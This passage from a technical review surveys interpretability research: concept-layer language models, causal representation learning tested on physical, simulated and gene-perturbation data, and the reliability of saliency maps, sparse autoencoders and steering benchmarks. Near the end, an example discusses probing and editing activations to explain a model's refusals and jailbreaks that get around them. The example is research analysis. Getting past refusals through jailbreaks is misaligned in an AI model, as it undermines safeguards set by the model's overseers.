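L_text is the usual loss for restoring hidden tokens. L_concept compares the predicted concepts with Atlas's labels. Since these labels apply to whole chunks, the model combines its predictions for the hidden tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ). For example, probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A cross-entropy loss compares this probability with the label. Atlas records only the concepts it found, but the loss treats every missing label as evidence that the concept is absent, which trains the model to miss concepts that the annotator overlooked.

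L_rec trains the unknown part to equal h minus the contribution of the correct labelled concepts. L_indep penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts to discourage them from duplicating each other, but covariance measures only linear dependence. For example, if the known part contained a standard Gaussian value z and the unknown part contained z², their covariance would be zero although z determines z².

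Early in training, the model mostly used the correct labels in place of its own concept predictions, which limits leakage. The share of correct labels it used then fell to a half and finally to zero. None of the four interpretability measures in the paper tests for leakage into the labelled values.

### How much passes through the unlabelled part?

The paper's main measure of how far predictions depend on concepts is

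(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|)/(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over predictions. Its value for the base model is 0.876. This is easy to misread, because the numerator includes the unknown concepts. Suppose the known part adds 2.0 to a token's score, the unknown part 3.0 and the remainder 0.7. The measure is 5.0/5.7 = 0.88. It would also be 0.88 if the known part added 0.1 and the unknown part 4.9.

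The published figure thus attributes about an eighth of the total to the remainder, but does not divide the rest between named and unnamed concepts. L_rec also raises the measure by moving information from the remainder into the unknown part, which does not make the named concepts more important. After the final stage of base training, each prediction draws on at most 32 known concepts and 128 unknown ones. A user can inspect all of them, but most have no label from Atlas.

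### Scaling, steering and benchmarks

Madsen and colleagues trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right language models of many sizes, with and without the concept layer, to measure how it affects performance. Their compute budgets spanned three orders of magnitude. For the left-to-right models, ten times as much compute lowered the best achievable loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. For the diffusion models, the figures were 11% and 15%. They conclude that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale.

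Part of the faster improvement arises because the library is the same size in every model, as the paper also explains. The concept layer therefore makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but 4% of Steerling-8B's, which put the small models at an unusual disadvantage. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72.

The four interpretability measures also improved with compute, though the forecasts for the full model were less reliable. For L_indep, where lower is better, a curve based on compute alone predicted 2.16, and one based on model size and data predicted 0.62. The actual value was 1.55. Instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, then raised it to 2.86, so the known and unknown parts overlapped more in the conversational version.

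Because each known concept has its own vector, a user can steer the model by adding a multiple of that vector to the model's internal state. The team tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality, and the last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
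|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The team attributed this to the model never having encountered an added vector in training. They then trained the model to activate the added concept and to produce words with a high lift for it. Steering improved, but its combined score only matched what describing the concept in the prompt had achieved before that training. Steering brings out a concept more strongly than a prompt does, but it lowers quality considerably. Building a concept vector into the model therefore does not guarantee good control.

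The base Steerling-8B model averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, about 10% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and their scores ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter lower than the 45.4% average of five peers.

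These comparisons cannot show how much the concept layer lowers performance at full size, because the other models also differ in their data and design. Measuring that would require training the same eight-billion-parameter model without concepts. The newest of the other models dates from early 2025, so the results also do not show that a concept layer would work in a model near the current frontier.

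### Outside tests of Steerling-8B

Barbiero and colleagues examined how many labelled concepts Steerling-8B's predictions depend on. They do not work for Guide Labs, but they are not fully independent, because Madsen and colleagues thank Barbiero for feedback on their paper, and Barbiero and colleagues propose a competing design.

They describe the tested model as the publicly available Steerling-8B, without specifying whether it was the base or instruction-tuned version. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the base model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, on 23 February. Since the test dates from June, this release is the most likely candidate.

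The test compares two sets of derivatives. The first measures how small changes in the input alter the vector from which the model computes its token scores, and the second measures how the same changes alter the K most active labelled concepts. If the first set can be written as a combination of the second, the prediction responds to the input only through those K concepts, and the test score is 0. The score is 1 if no part of the first set can be written this way. It fell below 0.1 when K was about 500, or 1.5% of the library.

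Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend substantially on concepts supervised with labels. However, they left the 101,000 unlabelled concepts out of the calculation. Most of what remains is a weighted sum of labelled concepts, so dependence on them is largely built in. The result shows how concentrated that dependence is, but it does not give the labelled concepts' share in the complete model, which Guide Labs' own measure also leaves unknown.

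The figure of 500 is also hard to reconcile with the limit of 32 known concepts per prediction. The two would be compatible if the test covered many token positions together or ran the model without that limit. When the researchers kept only the 16 most active concepts, the predictions depended on exactly those 16 but got worse.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the unlabelled part more directly. They trained small language models from scratch on simple stories, using 623 concepts from an Atlas-style pipeline, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct next token. A model that had to predict every token from its labelled concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model. Adding an unlabelled part removed most of this difference in three designs, one of them built like Steerling.

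The model built like Steerling responded strongly to steering. Suppressing a group of concepts reduced the probability of the associated words almost to zero. But it scored lowest of the four concept models on a broader measure, the average effect that changing a concept had on the next token. That comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers changed concept values directly in the other three models but added concept vectors to early layers in this one.

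The paper's own design trains the labelled part on a separate loss and stops the unlabelled part from influencing it. A user can then switch the unlabelled part off and see what the model predicts from the named concepts alone. This design had the lowest perplexity of the concept models when the unlabelled part was on, but switching that part off raised perplexity to about the level of the model that used only labelled concepts. Nearly all of the model's fluency therefore depended on unlabelled information.

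## Tests on physical, simulated and biological data

Nobody knows the true factors behind ordinary text, so tests of a language model's concepts have to rely on annotators or on the model's predictions. A stricter test needs data with known factors. Researchers usually generate such data themselves, under their own theorems' assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead used a physical experiment to test causal representation learning, which means recovering latent factors that may influence one another.

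### The light tunnel

The apparatus is a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end and a camera that photographs the light after it passes through two polarising filters on rotating frames. The experimenters control the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. These five inputs are the true factors, and the optics are the mixing function.

Pixel values rise almost in proportion to the brightness of the lights, except in the overexposed centre of the picture. The filters let through a fraction of the light proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, so parallel filters let through the most light and crossed filters the least. This fraction depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the frames form a halo that shows the position of each filter, so different inputs give different images. A small network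 trained on 5,000 images with their true inputs predicted the inputs of new images with an R² of 0.976, so the images contain the information needed to recover the inputs.

The main data set has 10,000 images from each of six environments. In one, a program drew the inputs from linear causal equations with Gaussian disturbances. In each of the others, an intervention also shifted the average of one input. Gamella and colleagues then built a noise-free simulator, in which a neural network produces an image from the same five inputs. If a method works on the simulated images but fails on the real ones, the failure must come from the difference between them.

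### How three methods did

The researchers tested one method from each of three families, including the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues for interventions and CITRIS for time series. CITRIS receives a record of which factor an intervention changed at each step, so it can assign its learned factors to named inputs. The researchers collected a separate sequence of 100,000 steps for it.

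| Method and score | Perfect score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, MCC | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, graph errors | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for the assigned input | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for any other input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method did not recover the inputs from the real images, and its five training runs produced very different graphs. It did fairly well on the simulated images, but its MCC of 0.891 may be too high, because the inputs influence one another and Joshi and colleagues showed that correlated factors can inflate MCC.

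The graph errors are harder to interpret. According to the paper, each intervention adds a constant to the target's equation. If the target's causes still influence it after the intervention, the theory of Buchholz and colleagues does not guarantee that the graph can be recovered. This gap in the theory can't explain the drop in MCC, however, since the real and simulated data came from the same interventions.

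CITRIS failed on both kinds of data. The factors it assigned to an input barely predicted that input, and some predicted a different input much better. Training for longer, changing the number of factors and fixing the assignment in advance did not help.

The third method, from the multi-view family, looks for factors that two kinds of measurement share. One view was the camera image, which depends on all five inputs. Another combined the current drawn by the light source with readings from two light sensors, one before the filters and one between them. This view depends only on the three colours. The last two views were readings from sensors that each measured one filter angle.

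The method recovered the colours well when it compared the images with the light readings, even though different colour settings can give similar readings, which the theory does not allow. Comparing the images with an angle sensor should have been easier, because the sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle. But the method failed to recover the angles on both real and simulated data, and only the sensor's encoder learned them. The same image encoder reached an R² of 0.993 when Gamella and colleagues trained it on the true angles, so the network could find the angles but did not do so when trained with the multi-view objective.

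### Noise, training and missing code

Gamella and colleagues suspect that noise is the problem for the contrastive method. The light source sets its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second. The camera and sensors register this as fluctuations, and the sensors add noise of their own. The filters change how strong this noise is relative to the signal, so the noise depends on the factors. In practice, the contrastive method assumes there is no noise. Its theory can be extended to noise that is simply added to the image, but this noise is more complicated. It would also violate the identifiable VAE's assumption that noise does not depend on the factors.

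The contrastive method has to detect what each intervention changed, and the changes were modest. For example, if an intervention shifts a Gaussian disturbance with variance 2 by one unit and changes nothing else, even the best possible classifier, given the exact factors, will identify the environment correctly only 64% of the time. Noise in the images makes the task harder. The comparison with the simulator supports this explanation but does not prove it, because the simulator's neural network only approximates the real optics and may differ from them in other ways.

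The other two methods did about as badly without noise, so noise can't be their main problem. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was the network design, the amount of data or something else in training. They had first repeated experiments from the original papers to check their code, searched widely over training settings, and asked the developers of the contrastive and multi-view methods for help.

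The researchers also had difficulty finding methods to test. Many have no public, documented code, so the researchers favoured those that do. Preprocessing and network design strongly affected some results, so someone who reimplements a method from its paper may not match the published performance. For instance, the contrastive method failed in early trials when the disturbances had a non-zero mean. Gamella and colleagues conclude that theory is no longer the field's only bottleneck and that reliable implementations matter just as much.

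Gamella and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment tests only assumptions about the mixing function, since a computer program generated the inputs and the causal relations between them were therefore artificial. A method that fails on such a simple system will probably fail on harder ones, but success here doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. They originally wrote that all the methods failed to recover the factors. After discussions with other researchers, they changed this to say that the methods failed to recover them consistently, which allows for the multi-view method's success with the colours.

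No later method appears to have done better at recovering the five inputs from the images. Researchers use the tunnel's data, but for other tasks. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts how the red light affects one of the light sensors, and *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) tests whether predictors keep working when conditions in the tunnel change.

### CausalVerse

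A simulator can produce far more varied scenes than a light tunnel. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides 24 scenes in four domains: people in furnished rooms, physical processes such as a ball rolling up a slope, robots handling objects, and traffic. The scenes have between 3 and 129 known factors. Users can change the causal graph and the environments to satisfy or violate a method's assumptions.

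Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison without meeting the assumptions. They used three physical scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and refracted light. The table shows averages over the three scenes. The supervised network trained on the true factors, so its score is an upper bound.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient Change (differences between environments) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
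| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multi-view learning | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity (few causal links) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods captured most of the information about the factors but left the factors mixed, with MCCs below even the 0.71 of the rotation example. The theory behind contrastive and multi-view learning guarantees only that factors are recovered as a block, so their low MCC does not contradict it. The theory behind Sufficient Change guarantees that individual factors are separated, but it requires 2n + 1 environments for n changing factors, and the test had only four. Mechanism Sparsity assumes a sparse causal graph, which these scenes did not have.

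Results on video were worse. In scenes of falling objects and of a robot at work, five time-series methods had MCCs between 0.17 and 0.25. Two of them, time-contrastive learning and the identifiable VAE, did not exceed 0.22.

Further tests with Sufficient Change suggest that the environments matter most. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, MCC clearly improved. In the pictures of people, using one room instead of four made recovery slightly worse, but giving images the wrong room label made it much worse. R² fell to −6.77, meaning that the variance of the prediction errors was almost eight times that of the factors themselves. A hospital that wanted to use its scanners as environments would therefore need reliable records of which scanner took each image. However, these tests cover only one method, and the simulated pictures contain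 no sensor noise, which is the suspected cause of the contrastive method's failure in the tunnel.

The training objective also affects the result. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) compared objectives on CausalVerse under the same causal constraints. In one comparison, a contrastive objective scored 0.36 for recovery and a clustering objective scored 0.16. A poor score may therefore be due more to the choice of objective than to the causal assumptions.

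### Interventions on genes

Biologists can make real interventions on a large scale. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they can raise or lower the activity of a chosen gene in thousands of cells. Sequencing then measures how active each gene is in each cell by counting its RNA transcripts, and also records which gene was targeted. Sequencing destroys the cell, so the data are unpaired. The latent factors are supposed to be biological processes that each involve many genes, but nobody knows the true list of these processes.

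Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, assume that each gene perturbation affects only a few processes. In their model, sVAE+, each factor follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but a perturbation shifts the mean of the factors it targets. The model learns which factors each perturbation targets, using a prior that favours few targets.

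If only the mean changed, the factors could still be rotated. The preference for few targets prevents this, as limiting the number of changes did for pairs. In simulated cells with 15 factors, sVAE+ had an MCC of 0.88, compared with 0.47 for an identifiable VAE with changing means and 0.46 for an ordinary VAE. All three had an R² above 0.8. Even here, sVAE+ identified the targets only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.51.

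Lopez and colleagues needed a different score for real cells. They used data from an experiment by Thomas Norman and colleagues (2019), in which the perturbations raised the activity of one or two genes in leukaemia cells. They withheld the 30 perturbations with the strongest effects and trained each model on the rest. Then they froze the decoder, fitted new factor distributions to the withheld cells, and measured how well the model described those cells. The average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 775.33 for sVAE+, 776.26 for an ordinary VAE and 777.87 for the identifiable VAE.

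sVAE+'s advantage was larger than the variation between training runs, but small for a measurement of 3,000 genes. The test also does not require the model to predict the effect of an unseen perturbation, since the model adapts to cells that have undergone it. Lopez and colleagues themselves doubt that a perturbation changes only a few processes in practice, because experimenters often measure cells hours or days later, when its effects may have spread.

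Zhang, Greenewald and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, predicted the effects of unseen perturbations. Their theory covers imperfect interventions. These leave individual factors undetermined, but under further assumptions they identify the causal graph and the effects of combined interventions. Their VAE encodes an unperturbed cell, shifts the factor that a perturbation targets, and decodes the result. Training compares groups of generated cells with groups of real perturbed cells, so no cell has to be measured both before and after a perturbation.

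The team trained this model on Norman's data from perturbing 105 single genes and predicted the outcomes of perturbing 112 pairs. R² averaged 0.98 over all 5,000 measured genes and 0.88 over the 20 genes that changed most. The 0.98 overstates how well the model predicts the effects of perturbations, because some genes are always far more active than others. If ordinary activity levels have a variance of 1 across genes and the perturbation's effects have a variance of 0.02, predicting no change also gives an R² of 0.98.

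Zhang and colleagues also sorted the perturbed genes into seven groups and learned a causal graph between the groups. The graph agreed with two known effects of the gene DUSP9, on MAPK1 and on ETS2. But the model had put MAPK1 and ETS2 in the same group, so both effects correspond to a single arrow in the graph.

### Comparisons with simple baselines

The simplest way to predict the effect of perturbing two genes is to add their separate effects. If a third gene has an activity of 5 in ordinary cells, 6 when gene A is perturbed and 5.5 when gene B is perturbed, its predicted activity when both are perturbed is 6 + 5.5 − 5 = 6.5. Zhang and colleagues do not compare their results with this additive prediction in their main experiments.

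*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven other deep-learning models with the additive baseline, again on Norman's data. Five were foundation models, large networks pre-trained on data from many cells. All seven had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, even though they had trained on half of the gene pairs and the baseline had used none. The effects of genes usually combine additively, and the researchers found significant departures in only about 4% of the cases they examined. The deep models were no better at finding these exceptions than a baseline that always predicts no change.

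For single genes absent from training, none of the models consistently did better than a linear model or the average of the training data. The most accurate predictions came from a linear model that had learned from perturbations in another cell type. Pre-training on large collections of cells helped only slightly, so for this task data from interventions were more useful than a larger model.

Other comparisons found similar results. In *Systema* (2025), simple averages performed about as well as three established models on ten data sets. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a simple baseline outperformed the best deep-learning models. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) extends the finding to a related task, predicting how a new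 group of cells will respond to a known stimulus. According to the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026), the question is still open because foundation models do better on the measures used in some newer benchmarks.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not test the models of Lopez or Zhang, so those models might still beat the baselines. But the additive baseline succeeds without any latent factors, so accurate predictions for gene pairs are poor evidence that a model has found a cell's real processes.

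Real experiments may not meet the conditions for recovery either. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that earlier theory, including the theory behind both models, assumes that perturbations affect every latent factor, which real experiments don't guarantee. Its own model separates the factors that perturbations change from those that stay the same, and is designed to recover only the changing ones individually. In simulations, adding a contrastive loss raised the MCC for the changing factors from 0.81 to 0.86. MCC can't be calculated for real cells because their true factors are unknown.

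## Comparison with attribution maps, probes and unsupervised methods

People who want to understand a model usually have to start with an existing one, trained without concept labels, environment records or data from interventions. Several older methods work on such models, and a few others change the training but need no extra data. These methods require less than the ones described so far, but most provide weaker guarantees.

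### Six other approaches

Pixel attribution scores every pixel of an image for its influence on a prediction and displays the scores as a map. The simplest version uses the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score S changes with pixel xᵢ. If S = 2x₁ − 3x₂, the gradients are 2 and −3. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Another variant, integrated gradients, uses the average gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

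*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and some random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's activations for the two sets, and the vector v perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The dot product ∇S·v is positive if moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises S, the network's score for "zebra". If it is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the concept's score is 0.8. Only the sign counts, so a tiny positive effect on every picture would give a score of 1. To exclude meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and test whether the score differs consistently from 0.5.

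A linear probe is the same kind of classifier without the gradient step. It predicts a concept label from a network's activations. Its accuracy on new examples shows whether the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use that information.

Self-explaining networks build the explanation into the model. Taeb and colleagues describe these networks as learning concepts with an autoencoder and combining them in a simple linear predictor, Σᵢ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), where hᵢ is a learned concept and θᵢ is its weight for the image x. A user can see how much each concept contributes to the prediction, but without labels, nothing ensures that h₁ represents size rather than a mixture of size and brightness.

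The β-VAE also learns its factors during training and needs no labels, but the 12,000-model study showed that a different random seed can give different factors.

Sparse autoencoders are the most common unsupervised method for language models. They rewrite a trained network's activations x as a much longer list of features h, most of them zero, from which a linear decoder computes the reconstruction x̂. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard loss as

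‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values. The list is longer than x because researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. Language models then write a description for each feature.

| Method | Extra data needed | When it acts | What is guaranteed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attribution | None | After training | Nothing about concepts | The map looks plausible whatever the network learned |
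| Concept activation vectors | Example pictures of each concept | After training | No recovery theorem, only a significance test | The vector mixes related concepts |
| Linear probes | Concept labels | After training | Nothing beyond measured accuracy | The network does not use the information |
| Self-explaining networks | None beyond task labels | During training | The prediction is a weighted sum of factors | The factors have no clear meaning |
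| β-VAEs | None | During training | Nothing about single factors | The factors depend on the random seed |
| Sparse autoencoders | None | After training | Recovery only under strict sparsity conditions | The features depend on the random seed |
| Concept bottlenecks | Concept labels | During training | Predictions pass through the labelled units, if there is no side channel | Leakage |
| Conditioning on environments | A record of each example's environment | During training | Separate factors, if their distributions vary enough | The factors lack names |
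| Learning from interventions | Data from interventions on the factors | During training | Factors and causal graph, under strict assumptions | Noise or weak interventions |

### Attribution maps on randomised networks

Attribution maps often look convincing because they highlight the object in the picture. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether the maps depend on what the network has learned.

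In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so a map that explains its predictions should differ from the map for the network trained on the true labels.

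Plain gradients and GradCAM, which shows influential regions instead of single pixels, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. The outline remains largely because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has the value 0 and therefore a score of 0, so the map traces the digit even if the gradients are noise.

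The results of these tests depend on the images, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. If an image contains a single object, a faithful map and an edge detector may highlight the same pixels, so a map that hardly changes when the network is randomized does not prove that the method is useless.

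Kim and colleagues tested whether people can read attribution maps correctly. They trained networks on photographs with captions written into them, then removed the captions to find out whether each network relied on the image or the caption. Fifty people used attribution maps to rate how important the image and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The scores from concept activation vectors closely matched what the networks relied on. But no one tested how well people interpret those scores, and the experiment covered only three classes and two attribution methods.

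*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept activation vectors can be inconsistent between layers, mixed with other concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears.

### High explanation scores on random networks

Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by an automatic explanation score. A language model writes a description of a feature, such as "days of the week", based on texts that activate it. A language model then uses only this description to predict where else the feature is active. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that sparse autoencoder features consistently scored higher than baseline features.

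Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied a test like Adebayo's to this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where every token received a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores were near chance.

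The control suggests that a feature can be easy to describe simply because it responds to a single word. In a random network, the word "Tuesday" still enters as the same vector every time, so a feature can respond to it alone. The description "the word Tuesday" then predicts the feature's activity very well, although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks responded to fewer distinct tokens than features from trained ones. Features also became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained networks, but not in the random ones.

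Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average score is not enough evidence by itself. The score did separate trained from random networks for their smallest models, and they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of value in trained models. Researchers still rely on the score. For example, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports 0.866 for its own design and 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same loss. The gap between the two trained models is informative, but neither number shows that a neuron reflects a learned computation.

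Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They kept some of its directions at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts in the language model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for full training. One of the three versions was less restricted than "near" suggests, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to the starting direction.

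### When unsupervised features are identifiable

Another symptom, which Squires and Ravikumar mention, is that the same sparse autoencoder can find very different features in the same data when the random seed changes. Their theory explains when this should not happen. Suppose two models fit the data perfectly, and a function τ converts the concepts of one into those of the other. Then τ must turn one permitted concept distribution into another and be consistent with the permitted mixing functions. The concepts are ambiguous only up to functions that meet both conditions.

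In linear ICA, for example, τ is linear because the mixing is linear. Requiring the concepts to be independent with variance 1 restricts τ to rotations and reflections, and allowing at most one concept to be Gaussian leaves only reordering and changes of sign. Squires and Ravikumar's theorem also covers data with added Gaussian noise of fixed covariance, which many earlier results exclude.

For sparse autoencoders, the relevant assumptions are that each concept has a direction in the activations and that at most s concepts are active at once. Squires and Ravikumar use their theorem to recover the classic result that the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale if any 2s of the directions are linearly independent.

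Three concepts might have directions that lie in one plane, with no two parallel. If only one concept is active at a time, all the data lie on three lines, and the learner can identify the directions. If two can be active together, the data fill the plane, and three other directions could describe them just as well. The condition fails in this second case because it would require four independent directions in two dimensions.

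The same problem arises with overlapping human concepts. If "premium" is the sum of the directions for size and brightness, the three are linearly dependent, and the theorem applies only when no more than one of them is active at a time. The theorem also assumes that every combination of s concepts occurs. With 1,000 concepts and five active at once, there are about 8 trillion combinations, far more than any real collection could cover. Ordinary sparse autoencoders also don't enforce the condition on the directions, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

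Autoencoders may fail to recover the true features even from favourable data. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with 20 active on average. Any 100 of these directions are almost surely linearly independent, while the theorem would require this only of any 40 for 20 active concepts. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder that kept a fixed number of active features for each example recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. With more realistic frequencies, the first type recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mostly the most common features. The theorem describes models that fit the data exactly, and these autoencoders did not.

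Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from the language model's training objective instead. They show that, under certain conditions, its final representation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A·[log p(zᵢ|x)] + b

where p(zᵢ|x) is the probability that concept i has a given value in text x, and A mixes the logarithms of these probabilities for all concepts. The main conditions are that the text nearly determines its concepts and that the model's vectors for different next tokens are varied enough.

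A concept that is certainly present has log p = 0, so an ordinary sparsity penalty on log-probabilities, which pushes them towards 0, would favour models in which every concept is present. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the probabilities themselves, and they report better results than sparse autoencoders on several language models. But their theorem establishes only the mixture, and recovering the concepts from it still depends on sparsity. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well in practice, and that some of these may capture noise.

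### Detecting and steering concepts in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether labels help to find a concept's direction. It compares methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model generated texts that express it, and each label-based method received 144 labelled examples. Detection means recognising the concept in new texts, including some that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated the responses from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The table shows the average combined score.

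| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

Difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model towards it. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of additional weights.

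Label-based directions clearly did best at detection, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so many of the generated texts must have contained telltale words. The linear probe was among the best methods in the table at detection and the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept doesn't necessarily control it.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly partly because their features were badly described. The benchmark took its concepts from automatic descriptions of these features, which often miss more abstract meanings. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose a feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

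Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data from the start to name features. The data came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each site, they kept the 50 best matches between features and tags. On several sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompts. The comparison with LoRA favours the autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that the features already matched, while LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original list. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on AxBench's, probably because the new ones were simpler.

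### What an interpretability claim has to state

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often support one claim with evidence for another. For example, a probe may detect a concept but be unable to steer towards it, so evidence of detection does not show that steering will work. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

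Suppose a probe uses the activations h of one layer in a language model to predict whether the model will refuse a harmful request, so that p(refusal|h) differs from p(refusal). This shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it produces the refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both the activations and the refusal.

Next, a researcher replaces the activations with chosen values h̃ and compares the resulting refusal rate, p(refusal|do(h = h̃)), with the usual one. If the rates differ, the activations affect refusal under the tested conditions. But other parts of the model might have the same effect, and the result might not hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals).

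Finally, the researcher takes one prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded and asks which change to the activations would have made the model refuse. An answer applies only to that prompt, and extending it to others requires a causal model that specifies what stays the same across prompts.

The task determines how small the equivalence class must be. Telling whether lamps are large requires knowing the factors only up to an invertible linear mixture, since a linear classifier can use u and v as easily as size and brightness. Editing one property without changing the others requires separate factors. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need something in between, a group of factors that together contain the concept.

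A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The study inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than false conclusions.

### Is usefulness enough?

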